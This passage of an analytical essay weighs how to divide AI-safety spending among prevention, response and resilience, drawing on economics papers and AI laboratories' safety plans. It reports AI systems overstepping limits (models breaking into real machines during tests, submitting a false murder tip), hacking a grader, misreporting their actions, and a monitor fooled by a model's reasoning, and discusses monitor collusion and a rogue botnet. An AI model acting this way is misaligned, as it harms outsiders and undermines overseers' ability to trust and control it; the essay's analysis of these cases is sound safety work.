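Even the strong case depends on each further halving of risk within a layer costing more than the last. If the cost of a halving stayed constant, at 4 units for prevention, 3 for response and 2 for resilience, the agency should spend its whole budget on resilience, whatever the budget's size. Spending 12 units on resilience would buy six halvings and leave 1.6% of the risk, while splitting them equally among the three layers would buy four and a third halvings and leave 5.0%.

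The chances of failure of layers against the same risk multiply, so halving one layer's chance of failure halves the overall risk, whether that chance starts at 40% or 1%. Splitting money across layers is therefore better than concentrating it only if each successive halving costs more than the last. This holds even though the first halving cuts a 40% chance of failure by 20 points and the next by only 10. Those diminishing returns would be reason enough to spread money across separate risks, such as the epidemic and the break-ins, because their losses add up and a risk that is already small is hardly worth reducing further.

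Correlation between safeguards in the same layer is one good reason to expect that strengthening every layer will work better than concentrating on one. If equally good safeguards failed independently, each would cut the layer's failures by the same factor. But when they share a common cause of failure, as in the beta-factor model, adding more soon achieves almost nothing. Even a mediocre safeguard in a neglected layer then reduces risk more, provided that the common cause doesn't affect it too.

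### When the layers share a weakness

Despite that proviso, the product $c \cdot g \cdot e$ is exact however correlated the layers are, because $g$ and $e$ are conditional probabilities. By definition, $g$ is how often response fails when prevention has failed, so it already includes the effect of any common cause of the two failures.

It is hard to estimate, because a safeguard's failure rate when tested alone can be too low for the later layers. Suppose each layer has one of the three safeguards from the beta-factor example, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time when tested alone. If prevention has failed, there is a fair chance that the common cause was responsible, so $g$, the chance that response fails too, is 18%. If response has also failed, the common cause is the likelier explanation, and $e$, the chance that resilience then fails, is 59%. A planner who entered 10% for all three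 layers would miss this, and a resilience plan that works in nine out of ten exercises would fail more often than not when it was needed.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such causes "underlying risk factors". A regional war, for instance, might never threaten extinction itself, but it could hinder the international cooperation that several layers depend on. They also cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion prevented planes from using the normal safeguard of separate routes for taxiing and take-off. They say it is an open question whether money does the most good when spent on particular risks, groups of risks or underlying factors.

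Their allocation rule leaves out interactions between layers, as they acknowledge. In the rule, each layer's failure probability depends only on the money spent on that layer. But a traffic restriction during a pandemic, one of their examples of a response measure, could slow research on a treatment and so weaken resilience. The rule also doesn't cover how to divide money between different risks, though they suggest extending the formula to several risks.

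### How AI laboratories use the idea

The leading laboratories all endorse defence in depth, but they mostly mean layering safeguards around their own models, which is narrower than funding prevention, response and resilience.

OpenAI's undated statement *How we think about safety and alignment* includes the principle "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy". OpenAI thinks it likely that no single intervention is the solution, and takes aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as its models. Its layers include several kinds of safety training, monitoring after release and information security, and all of them would have to fail for an incident to occur. This is true of any stack of safeguards, and it leaves open how often the layers fail together, which nuclear engineers quantify. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards both individually and end to end, and the end-to-end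 tests are the ones that could expose a shared weakness.

More recently, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It then rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth and monitoring that tracks where a whole sequence of actions is heading, since each action might look harmless alone.

Google DeepMind's plan, set out by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is more detailed. It has two lines of defence against misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The first is to train the model not to do this. They expect that "in practice there will remain some holes", so the second treats the model like an employee who might be a spy, with restricted access and constant monitoring. The plan's defences against misuse combine training models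 to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, limits on who can use dangerous capabilities, and security against theft of the model. Shah and colleagues also want AI systems to help society prepare, for example by quickly patching flaws in critical infrastructure, so that an attacker who obtained a dangerous model still couldn't do severe harm. This is the closest the plan comes to response or resilience in the sense Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use.

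Shah and colleagues recognise some common causes of failure. They want different people to build the safeguards and to attack them in tests, to reduce "shared blind spots". They also worry that an AI monitor might collude with the system it watches, and suggest using weaker, trusted models as monitors. No single laboratory can control whether other developers adopt similar safeguards, and if they don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure system and get past every layer at once. The plan leaves out governance, which Shah and colleagues call "equally if not more important", and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. It also leaves long-term research such as formal methods outside the main approach, though they think it worth funding.

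Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses the word "portfolio" in a different sense, for research spread over three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are nearly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can avert it, and Anthropic expected its research to matter most there. In the pessimistic one, the problem has no solution, and the company's job would be to prove this and warn the world so that it could stop developing dangerous systems.

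Research on detecting unsafe systems is a hedge against the possibility that alignment is very hard. The difficulty of alignment affects every alignment technique, so in the pessimistic scenario they all fail, however many there are. Detection research is still useful in that scenario, which is a better reason to include it than its average usefulness.

Anthropic's current documents put more emphasis on layers. Its 2026 policy requires public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic also promises to give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response if its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The company would thus advise on the response layer and leave governments to pay for that layer. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the overall risk depends on several developers, and it declines to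 commit unilaterally to everything it recommends for the industry.

In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic lists a few things the models must never do, such as helping with a biological weapons attack, and calls these rules a "bright-line backstop in case our other efforts fail". The rules are trained into the same model as the general good judgement they are meant to back up, so a fault in training could damage both layers.

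The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, of which the company had found four by September 2026, showed how layers can fail together. The test environments were misconfigured, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and they continued their attacks despite signs that the targets were real. Anthropic says isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents, but that secure infrastructure "will always be only one of several necessary layers", and that the alignment layer fell short. It then tried its newer monitors on the records. Those that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably, but one that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The same mistake would therefore have defeated both the alignment layer and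 that monitor.

### Extinction or expected harm

A more basic objection is that extinction is the wrong thing to minimise, or at least not the only thing. Most catastrophes that start will never become global, and most global ones will leave survivors, but they still do harm. Let $D_1$ be the loss from a catastrophe, $D_2$ the further loss if it becomes global and $D_3$ the further loss if it ends in extinction. The expected harm is then

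$$H = c\,D_1 + c\,g\,D_2 + c\,g\,e\,D_3.$$

Halving $c$ halves all three terms. Halving $g$ leaves the first term unchanged, and halving $e$ reduces only the last. The change of objective favours the earlier layers because they are used more often.

The effect can be large. With the same 12 units and three response curves, and with the three terms equal before any spending, the best plan puts nearly 8 units into prevention, a little over 3 into response and less than 1 into resilience, even though prevention responds least to money. This plan leaves 15% of the expected harm, compared with 26% under the split that was best against extinction. But it leaves 3.1% of the original extinction risk, five times as much as that split does.

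The reply is that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out to reduce extinction risk, and their rule is sound for that purpose. Anyone who also cares about smaller disasters should put more weight on response than the rule suggests, and still more on prevention. On this reading, the two sides disagree about how much worse extinction is than a smaller disaster. If the harm of extinction includes the loss of every future generation, $D_3$, which measures that harm, is far larger than the other damage terms.

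Someone raising this objection could give more weight to lives saved in worse catastrophes, because of their long-term effects, and still expect the earlier layers to be more valuable. That depends on how steeply the value of saving a life rises with the severity of the catastrophe, which nobody has a good way to measure. Estimating each layer's effect on the risk of extinction seems more direct.

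But a very high value for $D_3$ doesn't by itself justify the extinction rule. Suppose extinction accounts for 98% of the expected harm at the start, and the other two terms for 1% each. After the agency spends 1.5, 4 and 6.5 units, the extinction term has shrunk so much that more than half of the remaining harm comes from lesser catastrophes, most of it from those that never became global. The next unit should then favour prevention.

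## The case for concentrating on a few risks

A planner can use the formula $c \cdot g \cdot e$ to divide money among the layers of defence against a single risk. Someone who faces many risks must also decide how many to fight, and two arguments from economics favour fighting only a few. The first applies to donors with too little money to change which cause is most urgent. The second applies to whole societies, because averting several catastrophes could use up a large share of their total consumption.

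### Why a small donor should pick one cause

Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, imagines a donor who plans to give 100 dollars to the aid charity CARE today and 100 dollars to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If the donor learned that a stranger had just given CARE 100 dollars, they would hardly skip their own gift to CARE, so the stranger's gift evidently hasn't made CARE any less urgent. The donor's own 100 dollars does exactly as much as the stranger's, so after giving it the donor should still prefer CARE and give it tomorrow's 100 dollars too.

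The mathematics is short. Let $U(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the good that $n$ charities do when they have $x_1, \dots, x_n$ dollars, and let the donor add a small amount $\Delta_i$ to each. Then

$$U(x+\Delta) \approx U(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i.$$

The donor's gifts are too small to change the slopes $\partial U/\partial x_i$, so the donor does the most good by giving everything to the charity with the steepest slope. The same arithmetic underlies a rule that Markowitz rejected for investors, which is to put all the money into the security with the highest expected return. Econlib (2008) makes an exception for a donor so wealthy and generous that their gifts could turn the world's most important cause into the second most important.

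Uncertainty does not justify spreading donations, because a donor who is unsure of the slopes can use the expected slopes instead, and the sum is still linear. *The one charity theorem* sets out the proof and allows two exceptions. The first is a charity so small that the gift itself causes diminishing returns. The second is a threshold, as when two projects each need a small sum to reach a goal, but only if the donor can predict where the threshold lies.

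Aversion to large disasters doesn't justify spreading a small gift either. A donor can build that aversion into $U$, and a gift of 1,000 dollars will still leave the slopes unchanged. A donor might instead spread a gift out of worry that it might achieve nothing. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that such risk aversion is out of place when the choice affects other people's welfare, and that donors should then maximise expected welfare.

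Correlation matters to a small donor only because it affects how much good an extra donation to each safeguard would do. The value of another filter for AI models depends on what everyone else has already funded, so a donor who thinks that existing filters share a weakness should give everything to a safeguard without it. The field can therefore be diversified even if every donor backs a single cause. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes how donors fund the best charity until it has no room for more money, and the next donors move on to the next best. This works when donors can see what others have given. If a thousand donors consult the same ranking on the same day, they may give the top charity far more than it can use.

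### What changes for a large funder

A large funder does give enough to change marginal returns. The best-known argument for spreading grants at that scale is Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written when he led Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as reducing global catastrophic risks, improving farm animals' lives or helping the world's poorest people.

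Karnofsky accepts most of the donor's argument. He aims to be risk-neutral, and points out that failing to do any good carries no penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. But he expects diminishing returns. For causes such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, he guessed that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

His example has ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Suppose the funder has ten units of money, and one unit does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview and 5 under the best. Suppose also that good rises smoothly with money, and that ten times the money always does twice the good. Putting everything into the best worldview then does 10 units of good, and giving each worldview one unit does 14. The funder does the most good, 15.7 units, by putting 53% into the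 best worldview and splitting the rest equally among the others.

The result depends on how much better the favourite worldview is. If it is nine times as good, splitting the money equally does as well as giving it all to the favourite. If it is a thousand times as good, the ideal split gives the other nine worldviews about 0.05% of the money in total. Karnofsky concedes that differences of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. In his own comparison, a donor who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's would find campaigns against cages about 10,000 times as effective as the best global health charity. He replies that he distrusts such calculations enough to regard the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value, so readers who trust the calculations more have little reason to follow him.

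He also offers an argument that applies even when values cannot be compared. Ten people with different values, choosing a rule before learning which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever becomes rich will fund everyone's cause up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's figures, this would halve what the rich person achieves by their own values, but the other nine would get far more than they otherwise would. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) develops this idea into separate "buckets" of money for different worldviews, sized partly by how credible each worldview is and how much is at stake if it is right.

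Whether criminals using AI or misaligned AI systems pose the greater danger is mostly a question of fact. A funder can therefore compare the two risks in the same units, and the only argument for splitting money between them is diminishing returns. How much extinction matters compared with harm to people alive now is partly a moral question, so an agreement between people with different values is a stronger reason to diversify there.

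Karnofsky doesn't recommend that someone who gives $100,000 a year spread their donations, and Snowden likewise thinks the persuasive reasons for spreading apply mainly to large grant-makers. Karnofsky set his threshold for spreading, tens of millions of dollars, in 2016, when far fewer people worked on AI safety. A bigger field can absorb more money before returns fall, so a funder of the same size now has less reason to spread.

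### What society would pay to avert a catastrophe

Diminishing returns can justify spreading spending across risks, but Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that even a rich society can be mistaken to avert every catastrophe, even when each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They measure a project's benefit by willingness to pay, the largest fraction of its consumption that society would permanently give up to avert the catastrophe. They measure its cost as the permanent tax on consumption needed to fund it.

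They assume that utility from consumption $C$ is

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the degree of risk aversion. When $\eta$ is above 1, losing a given percentage of consumption hurts a poor society more than a rich one. At $\eta = 2$, utility is simply $-1/C$.

Their opening example has two periods and two catastrophes. Consumption is 1 today, and each catastrophe will certainly halve later consumption unless society averts it. Utility in each period is $-1$ divided by consumption. If society does nothing, later consumption is 0.25 and total utility is $-(1+4) = -5$. If it could avert one catastrophe for nothing, total utility would be $-(1+2) = -3$. Giving up 40% of consumption in both periods would lower utility back to $-3/0.6 = -5$, so averting one catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption. Averting both would raise utility to $-2$ and is worth only 60%, since $-2/0.4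 = -5$.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the test on its own, because 40% is more than 35%.

| Plan | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society should avert exactly one of the two catastrophes, and it doesn't matter which. After giving up 40% to avert one, society would give up only a third of what was left to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it costs.

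The table assumes that the second tax takes 35% of what is left after the first. Martin and Pindyck call this conservative, because less would be left if each tax took 35% of the original consumption. In that case, averting both would give a utility of −6.67, which is worse than doing nothing.

The example also shows that background risk raises the value of averting a catastrophe. If only one of the catastrophes existed, averting it would be worth 33% instead of 40%. The other catastrophe makes people poorer in the later period, so they have more to gain from avoiding a further loss.

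### Benefits add, costs multiply

In the full model, consumption grows at a steady rate $g$ until a catastrophe strikes. Catastrophes of type $i$ arrive at random, $\lambda_i$ times a year on average, and each one permanently reduces consumption to a random fraction $z_i$ of what it was. Welfare is utility summed over all future time, with later years discounted at a rate $\delta$. For $\eta$ above 1 it works out as

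$$-\frac{1}{(\eta-1)\,r}, \qquad r = \delta + g(\eta-1) - \sum_i d_i, \qquad d_i = \lambda_i\left(E\!\left[z_i^{\,1-\eta}\right]-1\right).$$

Each type of catastrophe subtracts its own amount $d_i$ from $r$, and averting it adds that amount back. Define the benefit of averting type $i$ as $B_i = d_i/r$, the proportion by which $r$ rises. In terms of willingness to pay $w_i$ and cost $\tau_i$, benefit and cost are

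$$B_i = (1-w_i)^{1-\eta}-1, \qquad K_i = (1-\tau_i)^{1-\eta}-1.$$

The benefits of several projects add up because the $d_i$ do. The costs multiply because each tax takes a share of what the others have left. Society should therefore choose the set $S$ of catastrophes with the highest score

$$V = \frac{1+\sum_{i \in S} B_i}{\prod_{i \in S}(1+K_i)},$$

where doing nothing scores 1. At $\eta = 2$, a score of 1.41 is as good as having 41% more consumption for ever.

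Suppose society is going to avert Catastrophe 1. Averting Catastrophe 2 as well raises the score only if $1+B_1+B_2$ exceeds $(1+B_1)(1+K_2)$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{B_2}{K_2} > 1 + B_1.$$

A project considered alone is worth doing if its benefit-cost ratio, measured in utility, exceeds a hurdle of 1. In one of Martin and Pindyck's cases, with $\eta = 3$, averting Catastrophe 1 is worth 60% of consumption, while averting Catastrophe 2 is worth 20% and costs 10%. The ratio for Catastrophe 2 is 2.4, but the hurdle rises to 6.25 if society is also averting Catastrophe 1. Averting both is worth only 61.7% of consumption, so society should not avert Catastrophe 2, even though doing so would be worth twice its cost if it were the only project.

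The model assumes that the catastrophes strike independently, so none of this comes from statistical correlation. The catastrophes are linked because every loss and every tax comes out of the same consumption, which acts as a shared budget, though a looser one than the agency's 30 million dollars. The cost of averting Catastrophe 1 doesn't affect the hurdle. The hurdle rises because a society rid of Catastrophe 1 can expect to be richer, so a given percentage loss from Catastrophe 2 would hurt it less.

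The result depends on $\eta$. With logarithmic utility ($\eta = 1$), losing 10% of consumption hurts a rich society as much as a poor one, so the link disappears and society should avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. If risk aversion is high enough, society should avert only the catastrophe with the largest $(1-\tau_i)/(1-w_i)$, even if dozens pass that test. Martin and Pindyck report that economists usually put $\eta$ between 2 and 5, so the real case probably lies between these extremes.

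### Why choosing one at a time can fail

Averting the worst catastrophe first and then checking whether another is worth averting does not always pick the best set to avert. Martin and Pindyck give a counterexample with $\eta = 2$. Averting the largest catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of consumption. Averting each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. The benefits $B$ are therefore 1, 0.6 and 0.6, and the costs $K$ are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

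| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| Largest only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Largest and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 1.41 |

A planner who adds one catastrophe at a time starts with the largest, adds one of the smaller ones and stops at 1.39, because adding the other lowers the score to 1.37. The best plan omits the largest catastrophe. The mistake costs only about 1.5% of consumption here, but the only general way to avoid it is to compare every possible set. Some rules do narrow the search. Society should never avert a catastrophe when the cost exceeds the benefit, and if it averts one catastrophe, it should also avert any other that is both cheaper and more valuable to avert.

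Many small projects can add up to the same problem. If averting each of a long list of catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them at $\eta = 2$, nine at $\eta = 3$ and six at $\eta = 4$. Averting small catastrophes can also crowd out averting a large one. If $\eta = 4$ and averting each of many small catastrophes is worth 1% and costs 0.5%, then averting a large one that costs 10% must be worth more than about 15%, instead of more than 10%.

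These examples assume that society averts a catastrophe completely or not at all. Martin and Pindyck also consider reducing a catastrophe's frequency without eliminating it. Halving the frequency gives half the benefit $B$, but society would give up more than half as much consumption for it. At $\eta = 2$, if averting a catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption, halving its frequency is worth 33%.

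How partial measures change the best plan depends on how their cost rises. If each further increase in protection takes the same share of remaining consumption, the best plan is still nearly all-or-nothing and, except by coincidence, partly averts at most one catastrophe. But if the first steps against each catastrophe cost almost nothing and the last are prohibitively expensive, society should take some steps against every one, though it should stop sooner on each than a separate cost-benefit analysis would advise. So the advice to ignore some risks completely, like the advice to the donor, depends on returns that don't diminish much at the start.

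### Seven catastrophes and the value of lives

Martin and Pindyck apply the model to seven catastrophes, none of them caused by AI. Their figures for floods, storms and earthquakes come from records of 196 countries, and their other figures are mostly guesses. They convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Average number per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost to avert | Worth of averting, $\eta=2$ | Worth of averting, $\eta=4$ | Avert? |
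|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only at $\eta=4$ |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only at $\eta=2$ |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only at $\eta=2$ |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

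All seven projects pass the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion, but society should carry out only five at $\eta = 2$ and four at $\eta = 4$. Greater risk aversion favours the climate project because a climate catastrophe would be rare but severe. The bioterrorism project drops out because bioterrorism would be much milder, though ten times as frequent.

On these figures, ignoring the interdependence does little harm. Averting all seven catastrophes is worse than the best plan by the equivalent of about 1% of consumption at $\eta = 2$ and 2% at $\eta = 4$. Finding the most important project matters much more. Averting the mega-virus alone gets over half of the best plan's gain at $\eta = 2$ and over four-fifths at $\eta = 4$. This is a better argument for concentrating than the hurdle, though it depends on a guess that spending 2% of consumption would stop a mega-virus. Martin and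 Pindyck call the less well-documented estimates speculative.

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, treat deaths more carefully. They start from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The estimates average about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. At $\eta = 2$, a pandemic that killed 5% of the population would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. If severe pandemics come once in fifty years on average, as in the past century, society should be willing to give up around 10% of its consumption to eliminate them. The background risk of deep recessions accounts for about 40% of that figure.

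These numbers are less reliable than they look. Multiplying the usual value of a life by the US population gives about 3,000 trillion dollars, roughly four times the present value of the country's output over the next forty years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay. With values of a life less than half as large, they still find that averting pandemics is worth 4% to 9% of consumption.

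In this version of the model, costs still multiply but benefits no longer add, because the dead and the living count as two groups with different levels of consumption. Averting both kinds of catastrophe is still worth less than the sum of the values of averting each alone, but a planner has to calculate the welfare from each possible plan directly. The same would be true of any AI catastrophe that killed many people.

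### What carries over to AI

The hurdle matters most when projects are large. Martin and Pindyck (2014) observe in a working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes* that society should avert all three catastrophes in their counterexample if the costs and benefits are small enough. Halving every percentage in the counterexample is enough to make averting all three the best plan.

Most spending on AI safeguards is far below that scale. The agency's 30 million dollars is about two millionths of what Americans consume in a year. A hurdle of 6.25 would rule out a safeguard worth three times its cost, but not one worth a hundred times its cost. The agency's main constraint is its own budget.

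A long pause in AI development would be different, because its cost would include any growth that AI would otherwise have brought. If that cost came to 3% of consumption, it would equal the table's figure for averting nuclear terrorism, and a planner would have to weigh the pause together with the other large projects. The same would apply if society spent whole percentage points of its income on AI risk, as some economists recommend.

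Extinction doesn't fit the 2015 model. When $\eta$ is above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so society would pay any price to remove even the smallest chance of it. Concentrating all spending on extinction risk for that reason relies more on the choice of utility function than on evidence about the risk.

The model is more useful for choosing between one measure against a common cause and separate measures against each risk. Martin and Pindyck allow one policy to reduce several catastrophes, as when better intelligence hinders both nuclear and biological terrorism. Its benefits add up as before, but society pays for it only once. Suppose that, in the three-catastrophe example, a new measure would cut the frequency of both smaller catastrophes by 60% and cost as much as averting one of them. Its benefit is $0.6 \times (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.72$. Combined with averting the largest catastrophe,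 this gives a ratio of $2.72/1.875$, or 1.45, which beats the previous best of 1.41, so the plan now includes averting the largest catastrophe again.

That calculation may still undervalue work on common causes, because in the model each attack is either nuclear or biological, never both. If one cause set off two catastrophes at once and each halved consumption, the welfare loss in the model would equal that of three single catastrophes at $\eta = 2$ and five at $\eta = 3$. For AI, such a cause might be a flaw that many companies' models share and that criminals could exploit for fraud, hacking and weapons work at the same time.

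The advantage of a shared measure depends on how much it reduces each risk, and this is usually harder to establish than the effect of a safeguard designed for a single risk. If the shared measure in the example cut the two smaller catastrophes by less than about 53%, society would do better to avert each of them separately.

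## The case for putting prevention first

The projects in Martin and Pindyck's examples reduce the frequency of catastrophes rather than their severity. Many people who worry about advanced AI would also spend most of the money on preventing harmful events. They argue that some harms are permanent, that an event driven by AI could unfold too quickly for any response to work, and that a capable misaligned system might disable the response.

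### Permanent harm and fast harm

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare harm to a ripple in a pond. Anyone can start a ripple by throwing a rock, but cancelling it takes very precise work, which gets harder as the ripple spreads. Some harms, such as death, cannot be reversed at all.

Permanent losses limit what mitigation can achieve. The agency's epidemic has a 1% yearly chance and would cost 1,000 billion dollars. If 600 billion of that came from deaths and damage in the weeks before any response took effect, a response that stopped all the later harm would lower the expected loss from 10 billion dollars a year to 6 billion. Halving the chance of an epidemic would lower it to 5 billion.

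But an antiviral that reaches a patient in time prevents a death just as fully as DNA screening would have. Mitigation can't reduce the 600 billion because it arrives too late, so the argument from permanence is largely about speed. If a harm doubles every $d$ days and the response comes after $T$ days, the harm will have grown by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ by then.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two reasons to expect fast events. First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked as a swarm. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers)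 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

An incident in Philadelphia gives some idea of how quickly people now respond to AI failures. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip posing as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" nearby. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Detection took 72 days and reporting another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

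The harm was small. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). But a harm that doubled every week would have grown about 1,200-fold in those 72 days, and about 3,000-fold by the time the police heard about it.

The case is weaker evidence for prevention than it appears from those numbers. Nobody was looking for one false tip, and a large harm would attract attention sooner. The spam filter also worked at once, and it counts as mitigation if the event is the false submission. That may have been luck, since officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. But a more serious incident took longer to come to light. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine during a test, gained administrator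 access and viewed one person's personal information. Anthropic disclosed this in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

One more line of instructions might have stopped an Anthropic model from submitting a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is more reliable than adding instructions but makes the tests less realistic.

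By this formula, faster detection also greatly reduces harm. If a harm doubles weekly, detecting it after 7 days instead of 72 makes it over 600 times smaller. A harm's speed favours prevention only where even the fastest feasible response would be slow compared with the harm. For example, a program that started as one copy and doubled every hour would have nearly 17 million copies by the time of a response a day later.

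### A response that the system can attack

Mitigation also depends on someone noticing the event and being able to stop it. Amodei reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. A monitoring team that relied on such a model's own reports could miss the event.

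WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems. Such a switch could stop a model that runs only on the company's servers, but it might do nothing about a botnet on other people's computers.

Suppose that half of all events are accidents, in which the response fails 10% of the time, and half involve a hostile system, against which it fails 80% of the time. The response then fails 45% of the time overall. Halving its failures in accidents lowers that to 42.5% and cuts the harm by only about 6%, whereas halving the chance that events start cuts the harm by half. Spending on response would reduce harm much more if it could buy something that worked against a hostile system. Whether it can is uncertain, because attacking a scoring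 program is very different from disabling a shutdown, and the argument is mostly a forecast about more capable systems.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety measures can increase the expected harm from AI. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk. Chalk would help her climb higher, so her fall would do more damage. They apply the same reasoning to AI. If a serious failure is certain, if failures do more harm when systems are more powerful, and if safety measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful, then, they conclude, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

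Mitigation is meant to limit the harm when prevention fails, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would work against the most powerful systems. It depends on the same fallible bottlenecks as prevention, such as the people who implement it, the regulators who set rules and the devices that cut the power, and there is a realistic limit to how reliable these can get. Undoing damage also takes precision that causing it does not. Even if mitigation kept pace with the danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind by chance, and each lapse would do more harm as systems grew stronger.

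They also think it implausible that mitigation could be completely independent of prevention, because it is likely to affect when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year. A mitigation measure that also delays the failure by a year must then remove more than half of the damage to be worth having, and one that delays it by three months must remove more than about 16%. Even a measure that leaves the average date unchanged can do harm by making the date less certain. A failure sure to come in year 3 does 8 times today's damage, while one equally likely in year 1 or year 5 does 17 times today's damage on average.

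A shared bottleneck weakens both prevention and mitigation, so the point about bottlenecks is a good reason not to count mitigation as an independent layer, but not a reason to prefer prevention. The point about precision assumes that mitigation has to undo nearly all the harm, yet a response that saves half the victims is plainly worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation such as antivirals, unless it encourages faster development of more powerful AI systems.

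Their main argument is in fact harder on prevention than on mitigation, because the chalk is a preventive measure. Filters and alignment training that merely postpone the first failure would be the AI equivalent. The argument needs the failure to be certain, however, and the danger might instead end at some point, for example when researchers learn to align powerful systems reliably. Let $h$ be the chance each year that the first failure occurs, $N$ the number of years the danger lasts, and $2^t$ the damage from a failure in year $t$, as a multiple of today's. The expected damage is

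$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} h(1-h)^{t-1}\,2^{t}.$$

| Plan | Danger lasts 10 years | Danger lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No further safeguards, 10% chance of failure a year | 89 | 32,000 |
| Safeguards that halve the yearly chance | 68 | 42,000 |
| Progress at half speed, so that damage doubles every two years | 5 | 64 |

If the danger lasts ten years, safeguards that halve the yearly chance of failure reduce the expected damage by about a quarter. If it lasts more than fifteen years, the safeguards increase the expected damage, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. The twenty-year figures are unrealistic, because the possible damage is limited. With damage capped at about 1,000 times today's, the safeguards slightly reduce the expected damage even over twenty years, from 322 to 314.

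Slowing progress helps in every case. If the danger ends only once AI reaches a certain capability, halving the speed of progress would extend the dangerous period from ten years to twenty. Expected damage would still fall from 89 to 64, though the gain would be much smaller. So the argument counts against many familiar kinds of prevention but supports keeping systems weaker for longer. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

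### Proposals to slow down

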